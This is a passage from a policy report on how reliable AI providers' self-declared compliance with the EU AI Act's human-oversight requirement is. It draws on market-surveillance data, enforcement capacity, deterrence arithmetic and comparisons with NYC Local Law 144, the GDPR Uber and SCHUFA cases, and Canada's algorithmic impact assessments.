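A company that sells hiring software, by contrast, has to register under its own name and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it. Its customers are businesses that sign contracts, ask questions and may sue. In these respects it is more like an established maker of refrigerators, nearly all of which passed, than the seller of a €10 torch.

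Traceability does not fully explain the failures. A 61% failure rate in shops is still high, even for a sample chosen according to risk. Neither price nor country of manufacture seemed to affect whether weighing instruments passed. In the UK's test of popular products, harmful faults were about as common in shops (11%) as online (12%).

Software also avoids some of the faults that affect physical goods. A toaster manufacturer can test a perfect prototype and then receive a bad batch of cable, whereas every copy of a software version is the same. But an AI provider that builds its product on another company's model still depends on a supplier. An update to that model could change which errors reach the overseer, even if the screen stays the same.

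The biggest difference is that every product category in these campaigns, including those that did badly, has tests with pass marks. A refrigerator manufacturer, for example, can measure how much electricity its product uses and compare the result with a legal limit, and another laboratory can repeat the measurement. None of the campaigns covered a requirement as open as "can be effectively overseen", so they can't show how often manufacturers would wrongly declare that they had met one.

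It seems likely that AI providers would wrongly declare conformity more often than toy makers do. The makers of climbing toys could have found out whether their products were stable before signing, and most of the toys sampled still failed. The ranking company would also have to design its own test, so it could make honest mistakes in the design as well as go wrong for all the reasons toy makers do.

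After nine of ten solid-fuel boilers failed, the authorities asked manufacturers to correct the performance figures they had measured themselves and declared in their documentation. The authorities could do this because a laboratory had measured the boilers again. If the ranking company reports that recruiters catch 80% of errors, an inspector would need recruiters, realistic applications and an agreed list of errors to check the figure.

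Missing information also matters more for human oversight of AI than for most goods. A motor still works without the right data sheet, and the authorities saw no direct safety problem in the 15 motors that lacked product information. But if the ranking company's instructions omit that recruiters need three minutes per application, an employer may assign far too few recruiters, and errors will get through. The fact that 49% of products failed on warnings, markings or instructions in 2024 is therefore more worrying for AI than for goods, where such faults are generally low-risk.

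Finally, official failure rates for AI could look better than those for toys because inspectors have less to measure. Suppose oversight is ineffective in 40% of declared systems, but inspectors can prove a breach in only a quarter of those, such as systems whose stop button doesn't work. Even if they tested a random sample, they would report a failure rate of 10%. They would find no fault in the other 30%, where every function exists but overseers still miss the errors.

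## How likely a false declaration is to be discovered

Suppose the CV-ranking company's declaration is false because changing a ranking takes so many clicks and written justifications that recruiters at most of its customers have given up and approve every shortlist. Once the tool is on sale, only the company's own monitoring, a report or complaint, or an inspection can reveal the fault.

### Monitoring and logs

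The European Commission's *Article 72* requires a provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance for as long as the system is in use, so that it can evaluate whether the system still complies, including with the oversight requirement. However, the provider does the evaluation itself, and Article 72 does not require it to publish the results or send them to an authority.

The provider also depends on deployers for much of the data. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider where relevant, but an employer has little reason to volunteer that its recruiters approve everything the system recommends. If the deployer is a police force, the provider's monitoring duty does not cover sensitive operational data.

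The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin. It could use the template to ask providers to include a re-examination of approved outputs, because override rates alone reveal very little.

A system's automatic logs could be much better evidence. If a recruiter approved 400 applications in 20 minutes, the logs would show an average of three seconds on each, which is too little time to read them. Slow approvals prove less, since a recruiter can leave an application open without looking at it.

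The Act's text, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the 2026 changes marked, does not guarantee that a hiring tool's logs contain these times. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must identify the people who verified each match. The minimum retention period is generally six months, so the record of a rejection in January may be deleted by August, before anyone asks for it.

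### Incidents and complaints

Providers must report a serious incident to the authority in the member state where it occurred. The Act's definition, quoted in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. It also covers breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, which can include discrimination in hiring.

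The European Commission's *Article 73* generally gives the provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident after it or the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. According to Freshfields, a deployer that cannot reach the provider within 24 hours takes over the provider's duties.

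The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, an indirect causal link between the system and the harm is enough. This matters for human oversight because a system that only makes recommendations does harm through the person who accepts them. Otherwise, a provider could argue that a doctor who accepted the system's wrong analysis had caused the harm.

If a patient died, someone would probably ask how the doctor had used the system. Harm caused by the ranking company's software is unlikely to be as visible. Discrimination usually shows up as a pattern across many applicants, but each applicant sees only their own rejection. If the software misreads a date and ranks a strong applicant last, and the recruiter approves the ranking, oversight has failed, but probably without a serious incident.

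Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, as EduVerse's *Remedies and penalties* explains. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The employer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But an employer could truthfully answer that the software ranked the applicant 212th and a recruiter confirmed the result, without mentioning that the recruiter spent three seconds on the review. New York City has relied largely on complaints to enforce its law on hiring software, and the next section describes the results.

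People inside the company are better placed to complain. A tester who knew in advance that the file contained errors could explain to an authority why the 80% catch rate means so little. The Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a confidential channel the Commission has opened for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and a public complaint tool for systems the Commission supervises itself.

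The EU database contains no test results, so it would not expose the recruiters. But providers must register most Annex III systems, including those they consider exempt, so inspectors could draw a random sample from the database, and they have no such list for toys or camping cookers. By testing 100 systems with a test that assessors agreed on, inspectors could estimate the reliability of declarations to within about ten percentage points.

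### What an inspector can demand

The European Commission's *Article 74* gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, where they need it for their work. They can see source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if tests and checks based on the documentation and data have been exhausted or proved insufficient. That restriction matters little for checking human oversight, since the code would show how the software ranks applicants but not whether recruiters read the applications.

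An inspector can learn more from the technical file. If it records that the twelve testers were employees who knew about the planted errors, the inspector can see within an hour that the test was weak. But a weak test does not prove that oversight is ineffective, and the company could reply that its screen works well in practice. To find out whether it does, the inspector would have to watch people use it.

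The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) lets authorities make unannounced inspections and acquire samples under a cover identity. The AI Act extends these powers to AI systems and to deployers as well as providers. An authority could obtain the ranking software by posing as an ordinary customer, plant 20 errors and ask a group of recruiters to use it under a realistic workload. It could also visit several employers and examine their logs. Poor staffing may explain why recruiters at one employer approve everything, but if the same happens at nine employers out of ten, the software's screen is a more likely cause.

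Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, might seek a test like this. Under the 2026 amendments, they request the documents they need through the market surveillance authority. If the documents are not enough to establish whether a breach of fundamental rights has occurred, they can ask the authority to organise technical testing. The authority would still need staff to do this.

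### Who would do the inspecting

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had a contact point on the European Commission's list, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). Three of those eight were still waiting for a final national decision in the April version of the list, on the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

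The tracking website artificialintelligenceact.eu showed more progress by 17 June 2026. Nine member states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which designates notified bodies. Twelve had named one of the two, made an announcement or proposed legislation, and six had taken no visible steps. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July and gave a central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). A week later, Denmark still had no national supervisor, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

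A country can designate an authority without giving it inspectors, and there do not seem to be any EU-wide figures on how many staff these authorities have for AI. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland had designated about 15 authorities. This should bring in people who know each sector, but it could also mean that none of the authorities sees enough AI systems to become good at testing human oversight.

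In EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lawmakers moved some of the work to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. These are models that can do many different tasks, such as the ones behind chatbots. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising two groups of systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group developed both
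- systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

The first group has exceptions, including critical infrastructure, regulated products, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. If the ranking company builds its tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises it. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, but national authorities would still supervise employers using the tool. Effective oversight depends on both the tool's interface and the recruiter using it, but different authorities would then be responsible for each.

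The AI Office can enter business premises, question staff and order a company to preserve data. It can also appoint outside experts, who could include people experienced in running experiments on human overseers. If a company doesn't cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until it does. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must answer within four months.

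The amending regulation promises the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a later New York Times report, which put the AI safety unit at about 40 people and found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement.

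These specialists already have urgent work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Few of the specialists are likely to be free to check whether recruiters read CVs. The AI Office can recover its costs from companies it finds in breach, but only after a successful investigation.

Market surveillance of ordinary goods gives little reason to expect authorities to be well staffed later. When the Commission proposed the present Market Surveillance Regulation in 2017, it described authorities as often underfunded and constrained by national borders, and called for stronger deterrents. In the joint campaign of 2024, 65 authorities tested 407 products, or about six each. This is not their full capacity, since they also do other inspections, but it suggests that laboratory testing is expensive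 even when the tests already exist.

The regulation requires the Commission to evaluate it by 31 December 2026. That evaluation should provide more recent information on inspection capacity, and the Commission's announced revision of EU product law would be an opportunity to act on the findings.

### When a false declaration pays

For a provider that cares only about money, complying pays if

cost of complying < chance of detection × penalty

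A provider that signs a false declaration saves the cost of complying, such as redesigning the screen and running a proper trial, but risks a fine. If complying costs €200,000 and the average fine for a provider that is caught is €2 million, complying is cheaper only if the chance of detection is above 10%.

For the ranking company, a fine of €2 million is unrealistic. *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces Article 99, which caps fines for breaching a provider's obligations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is whichever is lower. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the medium-sized category. An authority could fine any of these companies €2 million only if its turnover were above about €67 million.

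With the cost of complying fixed at €200,000, the highest possible fines give these thresholds:

| Provider | Annual turnover | Highest fine | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | €5 million | €150,000 | Impossible |
| Small company | €10 million | €300,000 | 67% |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | 6.7% |
| Large company | €1 billion | €30 million | 0.7% |

The company in the top row would pay less in fines than it would spend on complying, even if detection were certain. The lower ceiling reasonably protects small companies from ruinous fines, but a trial with 20 recruiters does not cost proportionally less for a company with lower turnover. Fines therefore deter large providers much more than small ones, though large providers may also face higher compliance costs.

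Actual fines will often be below the ceiling. Authorities must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, how far the provider cooperated and whether it reported the problem itself. Member states may also provide for warnings. If half of the providers that authorities catch receive only a warning, the average penalty halves and the chance of detection needed to deter a false declaration doubles.

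However, a provider that gets caught usually has to fix the system as well as pay the fine. If the company with a turnover of €10 million has to pay both a €300,000 fine and the €200,000 it tried to save, the threshold falls from 67% to 40%. An order to withdraw the product could lower the threshold further, because lost sales may cost more than the fine.

A false declaration is discovered only if someone inspects the system and can prove a breach. In the invented example at the end of the previous section, inspectors could prove a breach in only a quarter of the systems with ineffective oversight. To reach an average detection chance of 10%, they would have to inspect 40% of all systems. If each system stays on sale for five years, they would have to inspect about a tenth of them every year.

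Even this average would be misleading, because the chance of detection varies by fault. A provider whose stop button does not work should expect any competent inspector to notice, so it has a good reason to repair the button. If the functions all work but the screen leads recruiters to approve everything, the provider may know that inspectors have no agreed test for this, so it has little to fear from fines, however large.

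Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which a vendor chooses how easy its product is to audit and how much to invest in preventing harm. A regulator can penalise harm only where there is evidence, which the vendor partly controls. In the model, the vendor makes its product just auditable enough that customers can buy it, and may then invest too little in preventing harm.

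In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 37% when customers find it hard to switch to a competitor and there are no independent audits. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong audit rights brings it to zero. These numbers are illustrative and not a forecast for the AI Act. The model also treats incident reports as evidence outside the vendor's control. Under the AI Act, the provider normally files the report itself, so this evidence is probably weaker than in the model.

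### What the formula leaves out

Customers who ask for proof may deter providers from making false declarations more than inspectors do. Suppose the ranking company has 30 customers and each has a 5% chance of asking for the test report before it buys. The chance that at least one asks is 79%. A large employer could write the catch rate and the test conditions into the contract, and refuse to renew if its own recruiters do much worse. But some employers want fast hiring with a human name on each decision, and may prefer not to ask.

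A published finding can also lose a provider future sales. The AI Office must publish its non-compliance decisions and name the companies involved. For a company that sells only hiring software, losing two or three large customers could easily cost more than a €300,000 fine, while the same loss might hardly affect a company with many products.

Civil liability has the advantage of not depending on an inspector. In Burnat and Davidson's model, making vendors pay for harmful outcomes keeps them under pressure even when detection is weak. In the EU, this works better for some systems than for others. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. A patient might therefore have a claim against the provider of a diagnostic system, but a rejected job applicant would generally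 have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination. According to Uuk, some members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to the AI Act.

Fines deter honest mistakes much less than deliberate false declarations. The managing director who trusts the 80% catch rate does not weigh a fine against the cost of complying, because they believe the company already complies. A possible fine might persuade them to pay for a better trial, but only if they suspect a problem with the first one.

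In the invented example from the beginning of this report, providers signed 89 declarations, of which 57 were true and 32 false. Suppose 24 of the false ones were honest mistakes and eight were deliberate. If the threat of fines persuaded all eight dishonest providers to fix their systems, 65 of the 89 declarations would be true, and reliability would rise from 64% to 73%. The other 24 would still be false, signed in good faith.

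## Declared human review under laws already in force

Declarations under the AI Act's high-risk rules are still a year away. But employers in New York, companies across the EU and government departments in Canada already judge for themselves how much of a decision a person makes or needs to make, and a few of these judgments have been checked.

### New York's test for human control

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

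These duties apply only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rule, reproduced with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), narrows that phrase to three situations. The employer

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

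Two employers could therefore use the same CV-ranking software, and only one would need an audit. Suppose an employer weights the software's score at 30% and the recruiter's ratings of experience and motivation at 35% each. The tool appears to fall outside the rule. But if the software's scores run from 0 to 100 while the recruiter rates nearly everyone between 70 and 75, the software can change a candidate's total by up to 30 points, while the recruiter's ratings usually change it by no more than 3.5. The software then determines most of the ranking, although the employer can truthfully report that its score has the lowest weight.

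The employer decides whether its tool is covered, and it has an incentive to decide that it isn't. *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC’s AI bias audit law*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, explains that the law does not apply as long as human managers play the predominant role. This is fair advice for employers whose managers do play that role, but an employer that mistakenly believes this, or finds it convenient to say so, also saves the audit fee and avoids publishing figures that a rejected candidate's lawyer could use.

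The fines are a weak deterrent. The city can charge up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more.

### Searching for the audits

For that study, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 for audit reports and notices that a job seeker could find, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. After the researchers checked the results and asked employers for corrections, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

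The researchers found no published audit for about 95% of employers, but they explain that this doesn't show how many broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or may be withholding an unflattering one. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach.

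The researchers could not determine the compliance rate from the 14 audits because they had no reliable figure for how many of the 267 employers use covered tools. If the law covered 10% of the employers, about half of those had complied, but if it covered 50%, only about a tenth had.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Some of the 23 were probably right, though the researchers had no power to inspect them. However, several employers had posted statements saying that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools. That does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that outweighs every other criterion, even if a recruiter considers those criteria too. At least some employers therefore seem to have applied the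 wrong test, perhaps in good faith.

The results of the published audits were suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

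In a later and much longer search, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could locate up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*. They found more than the earlier search had, with 116 audits in 44 reports. There were more audits than reports partly because one report can cover several tools. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap is only suggestive. The city keeps no public register of audits, and some employers erased the previous year's report by posting the new one at the same web address.

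Even a published audit only compares how the tool treats different groups. It does not test whether recruiters catch the tool's errors or how much they rely on it. An audit can also hide differences between jobs when it combines their results, a problem that *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) says the city's guidance does not address. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 60 men and 40 women for the first, and 40 men and 60 women for the second. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the combined ratio is 1.0, which means men and women were selected at equal rates overall.

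### Checking the checkers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told city council members that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. She also said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and found one reason for the lack of complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the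 employer. Most applicants also can't know whether the law covered a tool that scored them, because that depends on how much weight the employer gave the tool's output.

The Comptroller's staff then repeated one of the agency's checks, a review of 32 companies that had published audits. The agency had found one problem. The staff found at least 17 potential problems, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. If all 17 were real, the agency had found about 6% of them. Some may not be, and the agency declined to investigate them fully. The count also can't be converted into a failure rate for companies, because one company could account for several problems.

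The agency had taken the 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. These employers had already published an audit, and most had presumably accepted that the law applied to them. The students had counted the few employers that published audits, and the officials examined how well those employers had done so. Neither group tested the claim that matters most here, that a human has enough control for the law not to apply. Testing it would require asking an employer for its criteria and weights, watching recruiters use the tool, and comparing the rankings with the final choices.

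The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools in its investigations. But it refused to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody has complained about, saying that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That argument is weak because so few complaints reached the agency. The agency may reverse its refusal, since it now has a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has also gained money, staff and a research division, and has made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities.

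### Article 22 and the value of a human in the loop

EU data protection law creates a similar incentive. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

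An employer whose software rejects applicants by itself therefore has to fit one of the exceptions in Article 22. If a recruiter meaningfully reviews each rejection, the article does not apply. The easiest way to make it look as if the article doesn't apply is to have someone click "approve" on every rejection. European data protection authorities anticipated this and wrote in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

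An organisation that claims human review can also avoid explaining how its system works. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but in the Uber case below, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal interpreted this right as covering only solely automated decisions.

### Uber's two reviewers

Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers argued that the decisions were automated. Uber replied that a specialised team investigated each alert, following internal protocols, and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam district court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in March 2021, "on the basis of this explanation", that there had been meaningful human intervention.

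Two years later, the Court of Appeal rejected the same defence. It held that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers. One weakness was the lack of examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent (WageIndicator, *April 2023*).

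The two courts considered the same review procedure and reached opposite conclusions. The first relied on Uber's detailed description of the procedure, which sounded careful because two trained employees had to agree on a decision. The second wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference to drivers. Uber could have strengthened its case with records showing what the two employees read, how long they took and how many flagged drivers they cleared. The number cleared would show that the reviewers could disagree with the software, though, like an override rate, it would not prove that they cleared the right drivers.

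The case also shows that testing a claim of human review can take a long time, and few rejected job applicants would go that far to find out whether a recruiter had read their CV. The drivers won only on appeal, and Uber then failed to comply with the ruling. In October 2023, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

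### SCHUFA and the bank that nearly always agreed

The German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated scores predicting whether people would repay their debts, had a different defence. It said that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score, it described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy.

On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank would refuse a loan in almost all cases if the score was too low, and this finding was decisive.

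The Court also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A company that sells CV-ranking software could be in SCHUFA's position if its customers almost always reject applicants with low scores. In that case, it could not defend itself by pointing out that each customer employs a recruiter.

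This test is easier to apply than the one in the Uber case because it requires only scores and outcomes. It measures the score's influence but, like an override rate, can't measure how well anyone oversees the score.

### Where the review was real

None of these checks produced lasting confirmation that declared human review was real. The District Court's ruling in favour of Uber came closest, but it rested on Uber's own account and was overturned on appeal. This does not show that such claims are usually false, because people go to court when they suspect that nobody considered their case. Judges therefore see mostly suspicious cases, just as market inspectors test mostly suspicious toys. In New York, nobody checked whether the 23 employers who said the law did not apply to them were right.

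Human review can affect outcomes. Recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex, for example, removed part of the bias in their software's recommendations. The researchers could establish this because they had records of what the software recommended and whom the recruiters chose. An organisation that actually carries out human review could usually produce similar records, and would have good reason to if challenged.

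### Canada's self-scored assessments

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. The questionnaire covers matters such as the system's design and the people it affects. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level determines which safeguards the department must apply.

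A system may make decisions without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The boundary lies between 50% and 51% of the maximum score, so a few answers about how serious or reversible the effects are can determine whether a person decides an application for a benefit or permit.

A department can help keep its system below that boundary by exaggerating how much its staff do. On the questionnaire, a system that only supports an officer gets fewer points than one that makes the decision itself. Underestimating the system's effects also lowers the score, and a lower level saves money because it brings fewer duties. If the system reaches the third level anyway, the department is tempted, like Uber, to appoint someone who signs off on whatever the software produces.

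Canada's arrangement is more open than New York's. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the final results of each assessment and update them when the system's functions or scope change, so outsiders can read the answers and object to them. The directive also requires peer review for higher-impact systems, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* describes how departments should commission and publish these reviews.

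There is some evidence that the assessments have varied in quality. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that departments often left the early ones to IT staff, who may know little about law or the effects on people's rights. One interviewee said that adding lawyers and subject specialists improved the immigration department's assessments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* records that people the government consulted during the directive's third review asked for better assessments that are easier to find, stronger oversight and a public register of systems. The government has since written a guide meant to make departments' answers more consistent.

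None of this shows how often departments score their systems wrongly, and no published study seems to have measured it. It is just as uncertain whether departments assess all their systems. Nearly half of the published assessments concern the immigration department, which may use more automated systems than other departments, or the others may be leaving some of theirs unassessed. Outsiders can't tell without a full list of systems, and the Cornell students had the same problem in New York.

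Accuracy would be fairly easy to study because the assessments are public. Two independent teams could answer the questionnaire again for 20 systems and count how many end up at a different level. Researchers could also check whether many more scores fall just below 51% than just above it, which would probably mean that departments are adjusting their answers to avoid the third level. A similar test for the AI Act would be much harder because providers do not have to publish the test results behind their declarations.

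### How the AI Act differs

| Law | Who makes the claim | What the public can see | What the claim gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employer | Nothing, if the employer decides it is not covered | No audit and no notices |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Organisation making the decision | Usually nothing, unless someone asks or sues | Freedom from the limits on automated decisions |
| Canadian directive | Government department | Results of the assessment | Fewer safeguards if the score is low |
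| AI Act | Provider | Declaration and instructions for use | Permission to sell the system |

In New York and under Article 22, an organisation avoids the rules by claiming that a human is in control. The AI Act mostly prevents this, since giving a recruiter the final say does not exempt a ranking tool. The exceptions in Article 6(3) come closest to the New York test, but a provider that claims one still has to register the system. If New York had also required registration, the students could have counted the employers who said they were not covered, and the city could have inspected some of them.

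New York employers also make a different kind of claim from providers under the AI Act. An employer describes how its own recruiters use a tool, which it can check by watching them. A provider declares that people at other organisations will be *able* to oversee its system. Providers have less reason than New York employers to invent human control, but they also know less about what happens in practice, so honest mistakes probably make up a larger share of their false declarations.

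The District Court's initial ruling for Uber shows the risk of judging those declarations from a description alone. A technical file can describe specialised staff, written protocols and a rule that two people must agree, and still contain no case in which a reviewer changed the outcome. To do better than the court, an inspector would need to ask for cases in which the software was wrong and check how the reviewers handled them.

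## The arguments over requiring notified bodies for AI

A notified body could ask for such cases before a system goes on sale. Under the AI Act, notified bodies mainly assess biometric systems and AI in regulated products, because providers of hiring tools and most other Annex III systems have to do their own assessments. Regulators, consumer groups, companies and testing firms have argued about that choice since the Commission proposed the Act in 2021.

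### What a notified body does under Annex VII

Annex VII sets out the procedure. The provider applies to one notified body and hands over its quality management documents and its technical file. The body then:

1. audits the quality management system against Article 17
2. examines the technical documentation, with access to training, validation and testing data where it needs them
3. asks for more evidence or further tests, and runs tests itself if the provider's own do not satisfy it
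4. issues a certificate, or refuses one and explains why
5. returns for periodic audits, during which it may test the system again.

A notified body can examine the trained model only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. A certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a product. The provider still signs the declaration of conformity.

Providers that assess themselves under Annex VI also check their quality system and documentation, so the procedures differ most from the third step on. Suppose the law required the CV-ranking company to use a notified body. If the assessor read that the twelve testers were employees who knew about the planted errors, the assessor could reject the 80% catch rate and ask for a new trial with outside recruiters. If the new trial was just as easy, the assessor could run a harder one. The company's compliance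 officer might have the same doubts, but the managing director can overrule that officer.

Requiring notified bodies would also bring repeat audits. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI requires only a one-time check of the quality system, with nothing equivalent to the surveillance in Annex VII. Two years after the launch, a returning auditor could ask whether the company had ever re-examined the rankings that recruiters left unchanged.

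However, neither Annex VI nor Annex VII requires a trial with overseers. The notified body works from the same vague Article 14 and unfinished standard as the provider, and could issue the certificate after confirming that the file contains a warning, an override button and a test report.

How much a notified body would add depends on how many bad systems it stops. In the invented example from the beginning of this report, 32 of the 89 declarations were false. Suppose a notified body had examined all 89 systems first, had never rejected a compliant one, and had kept the ones it rejected off the market:

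| Share of non-compliant systems rejected | False declarations left | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 64% |
| 25% | 24 | 70% |
| 50% | 16 | 78% |
| 75% | 8 | 88% |

Much of the argument is really about which row is realistic for AI, and what it would cost to get there.

### The case for self-assessment

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it argued that internal checks combined with strong enforcement afterwards could work for most Annex III systems. One of its reasons was that "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". Recital 125 of the final Act limits outside assessment for a similar reason.

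Five years later, expertise still seems to be scarce, at least for the most advanced models. *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a white paper by TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, and its partner TÜV AI.Lab, calls for independent testing and for building up the expertise to do it. But the shortage is partly a result of the law, because a testing company has little reason to train people to assess hiring tools if no provider of such tools needs a certificate.

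Supporters of self-assessment also argue that the provider knows the system best, including which errors it tends to make. This is a good reason to have the provider run tests, but a weaker reason to let nobody else examine them. Under Annex VII, the provider still does most of the testing.

The impact assessment for the 2021 proposal estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 2–4% of the system's value. At €7,500 each, checking all 89 systems in the example would cost about €670,000. If the checks stopped half of the false declarations, that would be about €42,000 for each one stopped.

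The estimated cost seems low for a tool that ranks tens of thousands of applicants a year, but high for one that three small schools use. The estimate may also be too low if it has to cover a proper trial with recruiters, and small companies would find that added cost hardest to afford.

Delay may be a bigger problem than fees. Suppose 2,000 systems needed certificates before the duties took effect, and each took an assessor 15 working days. The assessments would take 30,000 working days, enough to occupy 150 assessors for a year, not counting any trials with human overseers. A start-up at the back of the queue could run out of money while it waited. Google, in its response to the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, preferred self-assessment before launch and enforcement afterwards.

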